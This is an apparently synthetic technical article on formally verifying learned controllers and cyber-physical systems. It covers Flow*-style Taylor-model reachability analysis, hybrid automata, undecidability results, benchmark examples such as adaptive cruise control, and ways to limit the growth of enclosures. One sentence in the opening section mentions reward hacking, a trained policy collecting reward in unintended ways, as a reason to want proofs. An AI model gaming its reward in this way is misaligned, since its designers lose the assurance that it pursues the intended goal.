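# Verifying reinforcement learning controllers and cyber-physical systems with Flow*-style reachability analysis and proof assistants

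## What does it mean to verify a learned controller?

A controller is a program that chooses the inputs of a physical process, such as the acceleration of a car or the dose from an insulin pump. The physical process is called the plant. The controller and plant form a closed loop because each acts on the other, and systems in which software controls a physical process this way are called cyber-physical systems. Verifying a controller means proving, from a mathematical model of the closed loop, that the loop behaves as required from every starting state in a stated set, including those nobody has tested.

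Many controllers are now neural networks. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, define such a network as a sequence of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and either passes the result on or first replaces it with zero if it is negative (the ReLU function). In reinforcement learning, a training program lets the network act, usually in a simulator, scores the outcome with a numerical reward, and adjusts the weights to raise the score. The result is a policy, a function from states to actions. A high score gives no guarantee about states that training never visited. A policy can also collect reward in ways its designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, cite this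 as one reason to want proofs. Once training stops, the weights no longer change, so the policy is a fixed function u = N(x). A proof about it does not depend on how the weights were set, so methods for networks trained in other ways also apply.

### A car that follows another car

A standard test case is adaptive cruise control. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the version that verification tools face in a yearly friendly competition. The plant is a pair of cars, one behind the other. Each has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a, which obey

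x′ = v, v′ = a, a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²,

where the prime marks a rate of change and c is the acceleration commanded for that car. The third equation makes the real acceleration lag behind the command by about half a second, and its last term is air drag.

The rear car's controller is a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons each. Its inputs are the set speed (30 m/s), the desired time gap (1.4 s), the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. Its output is the car's command c. The network is based on model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises the next stretch of driving. The spacecraft-docking and robot-navigation networks in the same competition came from reinforcement learning instead.

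The initial set contains all the possible starting states. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 m along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s, the rear car starts between 10 and 11 m at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and both accelerations are zero. The lead car then brakes with c = −2. For the next 5 s, the time horizon, the distance between the cars must never fall below 10 + 1.4v, where v is the speed of the rear car. At the start the distance is at least 79 m and the requirement is about 52 m. A rear car that held its speed would still have more than 65 m after 5 s, so it would meet the requirement easily. But the equations of motion don't limit the network's output, so the proof must rule out outputs that would bring the cars too close.

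The network acts once every 0.1 s, or 50 times in five seconds of driving. Each time, it reads the state, computes a command, and holds that command constant until the next reading, a scheme called sample-and-hold. With a fixed control step δ, as in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023), the plant receives u(t) = N(x(kδ)) for all t from kδ up to (k+1)δ. Assuming a different update scheme can change the verification result. The tool immrax models the network as updating its output continuously, and under that assumption a pendulum controller violates a requirement that three other tools verified with sample-and-hold.

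### Hybrid automata

The cars move continuously, while the command changes in jumps. A system that combines continuous motion with discrete switches is a hybrid system, and it is usually modelled as a hybrid automaton. *Hybrid Automata* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues) introduced this model as a generalisation of automata with clocks. *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) defines a hybrid automaton as having finitely many modes and finitely many real-valued variables. Each mode has a flow, the differential equation that governs the variables in that mode, and an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system stays there. Each switch between modes has a guard, the condition under which the switch may happen, and a reset, which assigns new values to variables when it does.

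Schupp and Ábrahám (2018), in *Old-established methods in a new look*, illustrate the definition with a thermostat whose only variable is the temperature x:

| Mode | Flow | Invariant | Guard for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | x′ = −0.1x + 3 | x ≤ 23 | x ≥ 22 |
| off | x′ = −0.1x | x ≥ 17 | x ≤ 18 |

The system starts in "on" at x = 20, and the resets leave x unchanged. With the heater on, the temperature follows 30 − 10e^(−0.1t). It passes 22 after about 2.2 units of time, and from then on the guard permits the switch. At about 3.6 units it reaches 23, where the invariant forces the switch. The model allows the switch at any time in between, so even a single starting temperature leads to a continuum of possible trajectories, and a proof has to cover them all.

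The cruise control loop fits the same definition with one mode. Its variables include a clock τ with τ′ = 1 and the held command c with c′ = 0. The invariant is τ ≤ 0.1, and the guard is τ = 0.1. The network appears only in the reset, which sets τ to 0 and c to the network's output for the current state.

### Safety and reach-avoid

R[0,T] is the set of states that trajectories from the initial set can visit between time 0 and time T, and R[T] is the set they can visit at exactly time T. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, defines the reachable set as a union over all starting states, times in the interval and admissible disturbances. A disturbance here is an outside influence, such as wind, for which the model gives a range but no probabilities.

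A safety property names a set U of unsafe states and requires

R[0,T] ∩ U = ∅.

In the cruise control example, U contains the states in which the distance is smaller than 10 + 1.4v. A reach-avoid property also names a goal set G and requires

R[0,T] ∩ U = ∅ and R[T] ⊆ G.

The competition's navigation benchmark has this form. A robot starts near the point (3, 3), must avoid the square where both coordinates are between 1 and 2, and must be within 0.5 of the origin in both coordinates at 6 s. Some other benchmarks accept arrival at any time before a deadline, so different trajectories may arrive at different times.

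### Why simulation is not enough

A simulation numerically integrates the equations from one starting state under one disturbance signal. The starting states in the cruise control benchmark form a four-dimensional box (two positions and two speeds), and simulations can test only finitely many of the infinitely many states in it.

Random sampling can miss whole regions of behaviour. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan ran 5,000 random trajectories of an automaton with four modes and three variables, and only six entered one of the modes. At that rate, 100 random trajectories would have about an 89% chance of missing the mode entirely. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations failed to expose a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

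Simulation is still useful. Corso, Moss and colleagues, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe using it to find failures, find the most likely failure, and estimate the probability of failure. But that estimate applies to the distribution the tester samples from, and no finite number of successful random runs can prove that the probability is zero. Similarly, a thousand runs that reach a goal do not prove that a run from another starting state will reach it. A simulation supports conclusions about nearby trajectories only when combined with a bound on how far they can diverge, and a calculation with such a bound is already a form of reachability analysis.

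Maler describes reachability analysis as exhaustive simulation in a different order. The algorithm advances the whole set of states by a short time step, then advances the resulting set, and so on up to the horizon, rather than following one trajectory to the end before starting another.

### Enclosures and the three verdicts

For most systems, the exact reachable set has no description that a computer can work with, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. A flowpipe is a chain of such sets that covers all trajectories over the time horizon. Flow*, a tool for nonlinear hybrid systems, builds its flowpipes from Taylor models. *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan) describes these models as polynomials widened by an error interval.

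If the computed enclosure E shares no state with the unsafe set U, the model is safe, because E contains every reachable state. If E overlaps U, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain reachable states or only states that the model cannot reach. To prove arrival at the goal set G, it is enough to show that the enclosure at time T lies entirely inside G. If part of that enclosure lies outside G, the check is again inconclusive.

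Chen and Sankaranarayanan show both outcomes for an automated insulin pump. With one setting of the pump's algorithm, the Flow* enclosure proves that the modelled patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. With another setting, the analysis cannot prove that bound, so the glucose level may or may not exceed it.

Tools therefore return one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the enclosure meets the requirement. "Falsified" means the tool has found a trajectory that breaks it. "Unknown" means the tool could establish neither. Numerical integration makes small errors, so strictly speaking even a simulated violation needs confirmation. CORA, another tool in the competition, first runs random simulations, and if one of them breaks the requirement, it repeats that run with reachability analysis. An "unknown" depends as much on the tool and its settings as on the controller. For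 example, Sasaki and colleagues report an "unknown" from CORA on one double-pendulum controller that two other tools verified.

A method is sound if it never reports safety when the model analysed is unsafe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. The difficulty is keeping the enclosures tight enough to be useful.

### What no algorithm can decide

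Even a better algorithm could not, in general, eliminate "unknown" results, because the reachability problem is undecidable for all but simple classes of hybrid systems. For an undecidable class, no program can answer the problem correctly, in finite time, for every system in that class.

Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) closely located the boundary of decidability in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* They studied automata in which each variable changes at a rate within a fixed interval, such as a water level that rises by 1 to 3 cm per second. The problem is decidable if the model never compares two variables with different rate intervals and gives a variable a fresh value whenever its interval changes. Small relaxations make it undecidable, and clocks together with a single stopwatch, a variable that either runs at rate 1 or stands still, are enough. Their behavior is far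 simpler than the motion of a car with air drag. Doyen and colleagues note that the problem stays undecidable for the general class of interval-rate automata even within a fixed total duration.

A neural network can cause the same difficulty even when the plant is trivial. The proof by Schilling and Zimmermann starts from a machine with a program and two counters, which can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Whether such a machine halts is undecidable. They build a ReLU network with three inputs and three outputs that computes the next line number and counter values from the current ones. The plant only copies the network's output into the new state, so running the closed loop runs the program, and the loop reaches the state "line number = STOP" exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether the loop reaches that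 state would also decide whether the program halts, so no such algorithm exists.

This construction needs an unlimited number of steps. Over a fixed number of steps, a ReLU network and a similarly simple plant that start in a set with flat faces can reach only a finite collection of such sets, which a computer can in principle list. Nonlinear differential equations bend flat faces, so this method doesn't work for the cruise control model, which leaves over-approximation.

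Undecidability is also a statement about classes. Particular systems can be easy, and for the thermostat a few lines of algebra suffice.

### Unlimited time and proof assistants

A verification result for a 5 s horizon doesn't cover what happens after 5 s. Chen and Sankaranarayanan argue that a bounded horizon can still be acceptable because engineers often know that any failure would appear early, and because a model with drifting parameters may not stay valid indefinitely. Maler notes that for unbounded time, the step-by-step algorithm can stop only when a new step adds no states that it hasn't already covered, which is not guaranteed to happen.

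A proof can sometimes establish what the iteration cannot. The thermostat starts between 17 and 23 degrees. With the heater on, the temperature rises, but the invariant keeps it from exceeding 23. With the heater off, it falls, but the invariant keeps it from dropping below 17. Switching does not change the temperature, so it stays between 17 and 23 forever. This argument does not require computing a flowpipe. For realistic systems, such arguments run to many pages of algebra and case distinctions, in which people make mistakes. That is a reason to write them in a formal language, such as differential dynamic logic, and have a machine check them. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) explains that every hybrid automaton can be translated into a program of this logic.

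In a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL, a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The user states definitions and a theorem, then supplies a proof, often with the help of search procedures that fill in routine steps. These procedures may be large and full of bugs, but the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by one of a short list of logical rules. A bug in the search can therefore make a proof fail, but it does not produce a false theorem. Only a bug in the kernel could do that, so its designers keep it small enough for other people to read in full. A reachability tool ordinarily has no such kernel. It integrates, rounds, intersects and simplifies sets in a large body of numerical code, and a mistake in almost any of that code can drop a reachable state from the enclosure and cause the tool to report an unsafe model as verified.

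## How does Flow* enclose the solutions of a differential equation?

Flow* builds a flowpipe in short time steps. For each step it computes a polynomial that approximates where every starting state goes, plus an interval that provably covers the polynomial's error. A method that used only intervals would also be sound, but it would usually be imprecise.

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of numbers. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. The result always contains the true range but can be much too wide, because the arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could take a different value. Chen (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models*, gives the example x − x² for x between −1 and 1. The true values lie between −2 and 0.25, but interval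 arithmetic returns [−2, 1], or [−2, 2] if the expression is written as x(1 − x). A reachability calculation performs many such operations, each on the output of the one before.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model keeps the dependence on the variables in a polynomial and uses an interval only for what is left over. It is a pair (p, I) over a domain D. The domain is a box, with one interval for each variable, p is a polynomial in those variables, and I is an interval called the remainder. The pair encloses a function f if

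f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

The order of the model is the highest degree allowed in p. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 with the remainder [−0.02266, 0.02266] is an order-4 Taylor model of eˣ on [−1, 1]. The remainder comes from the textbook error formula for Taylor polynomials, which bounds the size of the error here by e/120. At order 1, the polynomial is 1 + x, and Chen gives it the much wider remainder [0, 0.75].

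If the system has several state variables, p and I have one component for each. Then p + I can describe a curved, non-convex set, which suits nonlinear equations because they bend boxes into such shapes.

In their 2012 paper, Chen and colleagues also require p to match the derivatives of f at the centre of the domain. Chen's later definition drops this condition. Soundness does not depend on it, because a badly chosen polynomial still encloses f if the remainder is wide enough.

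### Calculating with Taylor models

Suppose (p₁, I₁) encloses f₁ and (p₂, I₂) encloses f₂ over the same domain. The sum is simple:

(p₁, I₁) + (p₂, I₂) = (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂).

For the product, write f₁ = p₁ + e₁ and f₂ = p₂ + e₂, where the errors e₁ and e₂ lie in I₁ and I₂. Multiplying out gives

f₁f₂ = p₁p₂ + p₁e₂ + p₂e₁ + e₁e₂.

The first term is a polynomial, and the other three go into the remainder. If B(p) stands for an interval that contains all values of p on the domain, the rule is

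(p₁, I₁) · (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂, B(p₁)·I₂ + B(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂).

When x is between −1 and 1, the product of x + [−0.1, 0.1] and 1 + x + [−0.1, 0.1] has polynomial part x + x². The three remainder terms are [−0.1, 0.1], [−0.2, 0.2] and [−0.01, 0.01], so the new remainder is [−0.31, 0.31].

Products raise the degree, and without a limit the polynomials would soon become unmanageable. To lower a model to order k, Flow* splits p into q, the terms of degree k or less, and r, all the others. It keeps q and moves the range of r into the remainder:

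(p, I) becomes (q, I + B(r)).

Lowering the example to order 1 moves x², which lies between 0 and 1, into the remainder and leaves x + [−0.31, 1.31], which loses a lot of precision. If x ranged only over [−0.1, 0.1], x² would add at most 0.01, so discarding high-order terms loses little precision on small domains. A model of order 1 describes a zonotope, a centrally symmetric polytope given by a centre and a list of generator vectors, and several other tools work with zonotopes directly.

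To integrate a model from time 0 to t, where t is at most δ, Flow* integrates the polynomial and multiplies the remainder by [0, δ]. For functions such as sine and the exponential, it takes a Taylor polynomial around the middle of the argument's range and adds a bound on the polynomial's error. Division works the same way, as long as the divisor's range excludes zero.

Computer arithmetic also introduces rounding errors. Chen's example is the product of 0.872915 and 7.921103, which is 6.914449625. A machine limited to six decimal places cannot store that number, but it can store the interval [6.914449, 6.914450], which contains it. Flow* rounds each interval's lower end down and upper end up, so the final enclosure also covers the rounding errors.

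### The polynomial for one step

Let the plant obey x′ = F(x, t). The flow map φ(x₀, t) is the state reached at time t from the starting state x₀. Most nonlinear equations have no formula for φ, so Flow* looks for a Taylor model of it for x₀ in the initial set and t in one time step [0, δ]. The method assumes that F is locally Lipschitz, meaning that in any bounded region its values change at most in proportion to the change in the state. Each starting state then has only one solution.

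The flow map satisfies an integral equation:

φ(x₀, t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ F(φ(x₀, s), s) ds.

The right-hand side also makes sense for a function that is not the solution. The Picard operator P takes any candidate function g and returns

P(g)(x₀, t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ F(g(x₀, s), s) ds.

The solution is the only function that P leaves unchanged. Picard iteration starts with the constant function g = x₀ as a rough guess and applies P repeatedly. After each application, the algorithm drops the terms above the chosen order.

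The 2012 paper illustrates this with the equation x′ = 1 + x². It has the exact solution tan(t + arctan x₀), so the enclosure can be compared with the truth. At order 4 the passes give:

| Pass | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| start | x₀ |
| 1 | x₀ + t + x₀²t |
| 2 | x₀ + t + x₀²t + x₀t² + t³/3 |
| 3 | x₀ + t + x₀²t + x₀t² + t³/3 |

The third pass changes nothing, so the iteration stops, and the last line is p.

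Lie derivatives lead to the same polynomial. A Lie derivative is the rate of change of a quantity along a trajectory, computed from F without solving the equation. Here the first derivative of x is 1 + x², the second is 2x(1 + x²) = 2x + 2x³, and the third is 2 + 8x² + 6x⁴. Evaluating these at x₀ and dividing by 1!, 2! and 3! gives the Taylor coefficients of t, t² and t³, and higher coefficients follow the same pattern. Dropping the terms above degree 4 again leaves p.

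### Guessing and testing the remainder

The polynomial p only approximates the solution. To bound its error, the algorithm guesses a remainder I and applies the Picard operator to the whole model (p, I), using Taylor model arithmetic. The output has the same polynomial and a new remainder J. If J lies inside I, the guess was valid. Otherwise, the algorithm enlarges I and tries again.

Let x₀ lie between 0 and 0.5 and t between 0 and 0.1, and let the guess be [−1, 1]. The operator integrates 1 + (p + e)², where e is the unknown error. Expanding the square gives p² + 2pe + e².

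- The terms of p² up to degree 3 are x₀² + 2x₀s + s². Together with the 1, they integrate to t + x₀²t + x₀t² + t³/3, which is exactly p without its first term. The remaining terms of p², beginning with 2x₀³s, lie between 0 and 0.0374.
- On this domain p lies between 0 and 0.6304, so 2pe lies between −1.261 and 1.261.
- The squared error e² lies between 0 and 1.

The leftover parts add up to [−1.261, 2.299]. Integrating over at most 0.1 units of time multiplies this by [0, 0.1] and gives J = [−0.127, 0.230], rounded outwards. J lies inside [−1, 1], so p + [−1, 1] encloses the solutions, and so does p + J. (The general product rule would bound e·e by [−1, 1] and not by [0, 1]. The lower end of J would then be about −0.226, and the test would still succeed.)

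The smaller interval can now serve as the next guess. Repeating the calculation tightens the remainder quickly:

| Applications of the operator | Remainder |
|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] |
| 1 | [−0.127, 0.230] |
| 2 | [−0.016, 0.038] |
| 3 | [−0.0021, 0.0087] |
| 4 | [−0.0003, 0.0049] |
| limit | [0, 0.0043] |

The 2012 paper poses the problem for times up to 0.1 but bounds the remainder for times up to 0.2, which is one reason its intervals are wider than these.

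The polynomial is furthest from the exact solution at x₀ = 0.5 and t = 0.1, where the solution is 0.6320 and the polynomial is 0.6303. The true error is therefore at most about 0.0017. The computed bound is two and a half times as large because the integration rule multiplies the largest value of the integrand by the full length of the step. For the leading discarded term, 2x₀³s, this gives 0.0025, while the exact integral is 0.00125.

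Raising the order to 5 keeps that term and the other degree-5 terms in the polynomial. The true error falls to about 0.00009, and the same procedure gives a remainder of about [0, 0.00034].

A guess can also be too small. The interval [0, 0.001] maps to [0, 0.0039], which does not fit inside the original interval. Since the true error reaches 0.0017, no correct test could have accepted that guess. Doubling the guess three times gives [0, 0.008], which is large enough because it maps to [0, 0.0048].

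Most of the running time goes into finding and refining remainders. Chen speeds up the refinement by storing every interval that depends only on p during the first application. Because p stays the same, later applications recalculate only the remainders. In a test on a two-variable model of a jet engine over 100 time steps, this cut the running time from 9.2 to 2.3 seconds at order 5, and from 313 to 47 seconds at order 11.

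### Why passing the test is a proof

The test uses the guessed error bound to calculate an error bound, which looks circular. Here is the argument that the test is valid.

For a fixed starting state x₀, let the band be the set of all continuous functions of time that stay within p + I during the step. Taylor model arithmetic never loses a possible value, so if J lies inside I, the Picard operator maps every function in the band to a function in the band. We can build a sequence by applying the exact operator repeatedly, starting with p if I contains zero, or with p plus any constant from I otherwise. Every function in this sequence stays in the band. Because F is Lipschitz on the bounded region that the band covers, the differences between successive functions shrink fast enough for the sequence to converge. The operator leaves the limit unchanged, so the limit is the solution. The limit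 is also in the band, because the band includes its edges. The same reasoning works for every x₀ in the initial set.

The published versions rely on Schauder's fixed-point theorem instead. Flow* 1.2 (Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám, 2015) uses it, and Chen's thesis gives the details. Under the theorem, a continuous map from a convex, compact set into itself maps at least one point of the set to itself. Because the band contains functions that oscillate arbitrarily fast, it is not strictly compact, although Chen states that it is. But the Picard operator integrates, so its outputs have bounded slopes, which is enough for a standard form of the theorem.

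Passing the test proves that the solution exists for the whole time step and stays in the enclosure. For example, the solution of x′ = 1 + x² from x₀ = 0.5 goes to infinity at t ≈ 1.107, so every finite guess must fail for a time step of 1.2. Chen notes that the search can also fail because the initial set or the time step is too large for the method, even when all solutions are well behaved. Flow* then stops without a complete flowpipe, and a shorter step or a higher order may help.

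The guess can come from a user, a rule of thumb or an unreliable program, because the proof only needs the containment test to be right. This is also why a theorem prover can carry out the same argument inside a formal logic.

### From one step to a flowpipe

Each Taylor model covers every moment of its time step, because t remains a variable in p. A simulation gives states only at separate points in time.

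To continue, Flow* sets t to the length of the step. In the example, the states at t = 0.1 lie in

0.1003 + 1.01x₀ + 0.1x₀² + [0, 0.0043], approximately, with x₀ between 0 and 0.5.

This is the initial set for the next step. Flow* computes a new polynomial and a new remainder for solutions that start there, then substitutes the expression above for the starting state. The second segment of the flowpipe is therefore also a polynomial in the original x₀. The remainder also carries over, and over many steps it can grow until the enclosure is useless.

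Keeping x₀ in the formula helps when the initial set is large. Chen compared Flow*'s method with VNODE-LP, a program that encloses solutions in intervals, by using both to compute the two populations in a predator-prey model after 4 units of time.

| Starting populations (prey; predators) | Width of the prey enclosure, VNODE-LP | Width of the prey enclosure, Taylor models |
|---|---|---|
| 4.95 to 5.05; 1.95 to 2.05 | 0.206 | 0.077 |
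| 4.9 to 5.1; 1.9 to 2.1 | failed | 0.157 |

The Taylor models took about 9 seconds for each row, and VNODE-LP took less than a second for the row it completed. For a single starting point, VNODE-LP was faster and more accurate. The table is the more relevant comparison here because the purpose is to cover whole regions of starting states. An interval program can also handle a large region by splitting it into small boxes, but cutting each of n variables into ten parts produces 10ⁿ boxes.

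### Testing the flowpipe against the unsafe set

The user describes the unsafe set with polynomial inequalities, all of which must hold for a state to be unsafe. Flow* uses interval arithmetic to check whether they can hold in each segment of the flowpipe. If at least one inequality can't hold anywhere in a segment, that segment contains no unsafe state. Flow* returns SAFE if this is true of every segment and UNKNOWN otherwise. It doesn't search for a trajectory that proves the system unsafe.

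In the example, the enclosure for the first step reaches 0.6303 + 0.0043, or about 0.6346. If states with x ≥ 0.7 are unsafe, the step is safe. If states with x ≥ 0.633 are unsafe, the enclosure overlaps them and the result is UNKNOWN, although no solution exceeds 0.6321. At order 5 the enclosure reaches only about 0.6323, which is enough to prove the step safe.

Flow* can compute the flowpipe without the unsafe set. It saves the Taylor models in a file, so a user can later test them against a different requirement without repeating the integration.

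### What the user supplies

The input to Flow* is a model of the system, an initial set, a time horizon and, optionally, an unsafe set. The differential equations may contain an interval, as in x′ = 1 + x² + [0.001, 0.1], to represent a disturbance that varies over time within those bounds. The user also chooses the numerical settings. Chen's thesis includes a sample file with these values:

| Setting | Meaning | Value |
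|---|---|---|
| Order | highest degree in the polynomials | 8 |
| Step size | length of each time step | 0.02 |
| Remainder estimate | the guess for I in each step | [−0.001, 0.001] |
| Cutoff threshold | terms smaller than this move into the remainder | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Precision | bits in each floating-point number | 53 |

In *Flow*, the 2013 paper that introduced the tool, Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan call the integration of nonlinear systems "often quite fragile". Flow* can therefore adjust either the step size or the order during a run, within a range that the user sets. The remainder estimate then limits the error allowed in each step. If the containment test fails for that estimate, Flow* halves the step and tries again. If the step falls below the permitted minimum, the program stops and advises the user to allow smaller steps, accept a larger remainder or raise the order.

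Chen compared fixed and variable time steps on a two-variable model of a chemical reaction, over 15 units of time. With a fixed step of 0.03 and order 5, the run took 15.9 seconds, and the enclosure of the first variable at the end was 0.0096 wide. With steps that could vary between 0.01 and 0.2, the run took 4.7 seconds and the enclosure was 0.0113 wide.

The 2015 paper on version 1.2 recommends high orders with large steps over low orders with small steps. The number of terms limits how high the order can practically go, because a polynomial of degree k in n variables can have as many as (n + k)!/(n! k!) terms. With six state variables and time, that is 330 terms at order 4 and 6,435 at order 8. For systems with more than six variables, the paper suggests raising the cutoff threshold, which moves more of the small terms into the remainder.

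### Where Flow* comes from and where it stands

Berz and Makino developed Taylor models and the method of integrating differential equations with them. In *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, Makino and Berz trace these methods to beam physics and say their advantage is that they can follow large sets of starting states with very little overestimation. They designed the methods for purely continuous systems. Analyzing a hybrid system also requires finding which part of a flowpipe meets a guard, and there is no simple formula for the intersection of a Taylor model with another set. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan presented techniques for this in 2012 and released Flow* the following year.

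Their 2012 prototype completed 14 of 15 test runs, on systems with two to twelve variables. Ariadne, the tool they compared it with, completed six. Ariadne was faster on five of those six, so the prototype's advantage was the range of systems it could handle.

Flow* took part in the yearly competition for nonlinear systems in 2020, according to the *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (2020). *ARCH-COMP21 Nonlinear Dynamics* (Geretti, 2021) lists five entrants for the next year, and Flow* is not among them. It did not enter in 2026 either, when the entrants in the nonlinear category were Ariadne, CORA, DynIbex, JuliaReach, KeYmaera X and PRoTECT (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026).

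Flow*'s code is still used inside CROWN-Reach, one of the four entrants in the 2026 competition for neural network controllers, which includes the cruise control benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues explain that CROWN-Reach bounds the network's output with its own method and calls the Flow* library to compute the Taylor models of the plant. Another entrant, JuliaReach, also encloses the plant's motion with Taylor models, but uses its own implementation.

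## Why do the enclosures grow, and how is the growth held down?

Each step of a flowpipe starts from the previous step's enclosure. If that enclosure contains a state that the plant cannot reach, the next step must cover the trajectory from that state too, and the excess can grow from step to step. Some growth is unavoidable, because trajectories of a chaotic system move apart and a sound enclosure can't be narrower than the set inside it. But much of it comes from enclosing a set in a shape that doesn't fit it tightly, which is called the wrapping effect and was observed by Ramon Moore in 1965.

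### A rotating square

Moore's classic example is the plant x′ = y, y′ = −x, which turns every state clockwise around the origin once every 2π units of time. Suppose the starting states form a square with horizontal and vertical sides of length w. After an eighth of a turn, the reachable set is a square of the same size standing on one corner. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, point out that the smallest upright box around such a square has twice its area, so the box's sides have length √2 w.

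Consider a system that rotates a square set of states by an eighth of a turn at each step. An interval method stores only upright boxes, so after each step it encloses the tilted set in an upright box √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the computed box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide.

Shorter steps make this worse. Re-boxing after a turn by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees multiplies the width by cos θ + sin θ. A full turn in one-degree steps multiplies it by about 480, and this factor approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the steps get shorter.

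### What the polynomial keeps and the remainder loses

A Taylor model doesn't replace the tilted square with a box. After the first eighth of a turn, its polynomial part is approximately

x = 0.707x₀ + 0.707y₀, y = −0.707x₀ + 0.707y₀,

with x₀ and y₀ still ranging over the original square. The next step substitutes these expressions into the same formula and gets x = y₀, y = −x₀. After eight steps the polynomials are x₀ and y₀ again, and the set has gained no width. For nonlinear plants, the higher-degree terms also record how the set bends.

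The remainder is only a box, so it does suffer from wrapping. Suppose each eighth of a turn adds a new error of at most r in each coordinate. With plain interval arithmetic, the bound on the remainder after each step is √2 times the old bound plus r. The bound is then about 36r after one turn and 2.7 × 10¹²r after ten. Even if r is 10⁻¹⁰, the bound after ten turns is about ±265.

In a nonlinear system, a large remainder also multiplies the polynomial terms. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) warns that Taylor model arithmetic then degenerates into interval analysis and that the error accumulates rapidly.

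### Preconditioning

With preconditioning, the program describes the starting set of each step in coordinates fitted to that set. It writes each state as c + A·y, where c is a point near the middle of the set, A is an invertible matrix, and each component of y lies between −1 and 1.

Shifting a variable so that its range is centred at zero can make the remainder much smaller. Chen multiplies −x + x² by 1 + 2x − x², each with the remainder [−0.1, 0.1], for x between 2 and 4. Truncating the product at order 2 drops the terms 3x³ − x⁴, whose interval bound is [−232, 176], and gives a remainder 413 wide. After the substitution x = 3 + y, the dropped terms are −9y³ − y⁴, which lie between −10 and 9, and the remainder is 23 wide.

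The matrix A sets the orientation of the remainder. For the rotating square, A can turn with the set, so the remainder stays a box in the new coordinates. But if the plant squeezes the set into a thin sliver, a matrix that follows it closely becomes hard to invert accurately. Lohner's QR method avoids this by using an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects and is easy to invert.

This takes extra computation because each step needs a new Taylor polynomial in new coordinates. Chen compared three ways to compute it on 100 steps of the jet engine model. At order 5, the runs took between 2.2 and 2.8 seconds. When he added terms of degree 6 and 9 to the equations and raised the order to 11, they took between 914 and 1,607 seconds.

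### Symbolic remainders

Preconditioning reduces the error that a single step creates. *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2016) introduces symbolic remainders, which limit how errors accumulate over many steps. A program can use both techniques.

The polynomial for step i has a linear part, which is a matrix Φᵢ. The standard method applies this matrix to the old remainder and immediately boxes the result. The symbolic method stores the error box Jᵢ from each step and keeps track of the matrices that later steps apply to it. The remainder after step i is then

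Jᵢ + ΦᵢJᵢ₋₁ + ΦᵢΦᵢ₋₁Jᵢ₋₂ + …

The program multiplies the matrices first, so it boxes each error only once. After a full turn in the rotation example, four of the eight error boxes are upright and contribute r each, and the other four are tilted and contribute √2·r each. The total is 9.7r instead of 36r, and after ten turns it is 97r instead of 2.7 × 10¹²r. Nonlinear terms still act on a boxed remainder, so in nonlinear systems the method slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

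Chen and Sankaranarayanan tested this on a model of an enzyme reaction with two variables, whose coefficients could vary over time by up to 0.0002. Such disturbances create large remainders because no polynomial in the starting state can describe them. They aimed for a horizon of 10 units of time:

| Method | Step | Order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow* | 0.02 | 6 | failed at time 4.44 |
| Flow* | 0.002 | 7 | failed at time 4.51, after 182 s |
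| with symbolic remainders | 0.02 | 6 | reached time 10 in 18 s |

A step ten times shorter and a higher order hardly delayed the failure. With symbolic remainders, every step must update all the stored matrices, so the work grows with the square of the number of steps. Limiting the number of stored steps, to 400 in this test, makes the work grow linearly over long runs. When the store is full, the program empties it and encloses the remainder in a box once.

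Shrink wrapping, another remedy, moves the remainder into the polynomial part. Suppose the tilted square extends 0.05 from its centre to each side and has a remainder of ±0.001 in each coordinate. Enlarging the square by 2.9% covers both the original square and its remainder, so no separate remainder is left. The enlargement is permanent, and a very thin set needs a much larger enlargement. Makino and Berz's original theorem had a flaw that later work corrected. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* combines a version of the technique with symbolic remainders to analyse controllers that use gradient descent.

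### Changing the step size and the order

A program can save time by computing precisely only where the trajectories require it. In Flow*'s variable-order scheme, each step first tries an order one lower than the last and raises it again if the remainder exceeds the user's limit. The program can also choose a separate order for each variable. Chen tested these options on two chaotic systems, the Lorenz and Rössler models, each with three variables:

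| Settings | Lorenz: time; final width of x | Rössler: time; final width of x |
|---|---|---|
| fixed step and order | 768 s; 0.89 | 177 s; 1.40 |
| variable step | 523 s; 1.40 | 144 s; 1.48 |
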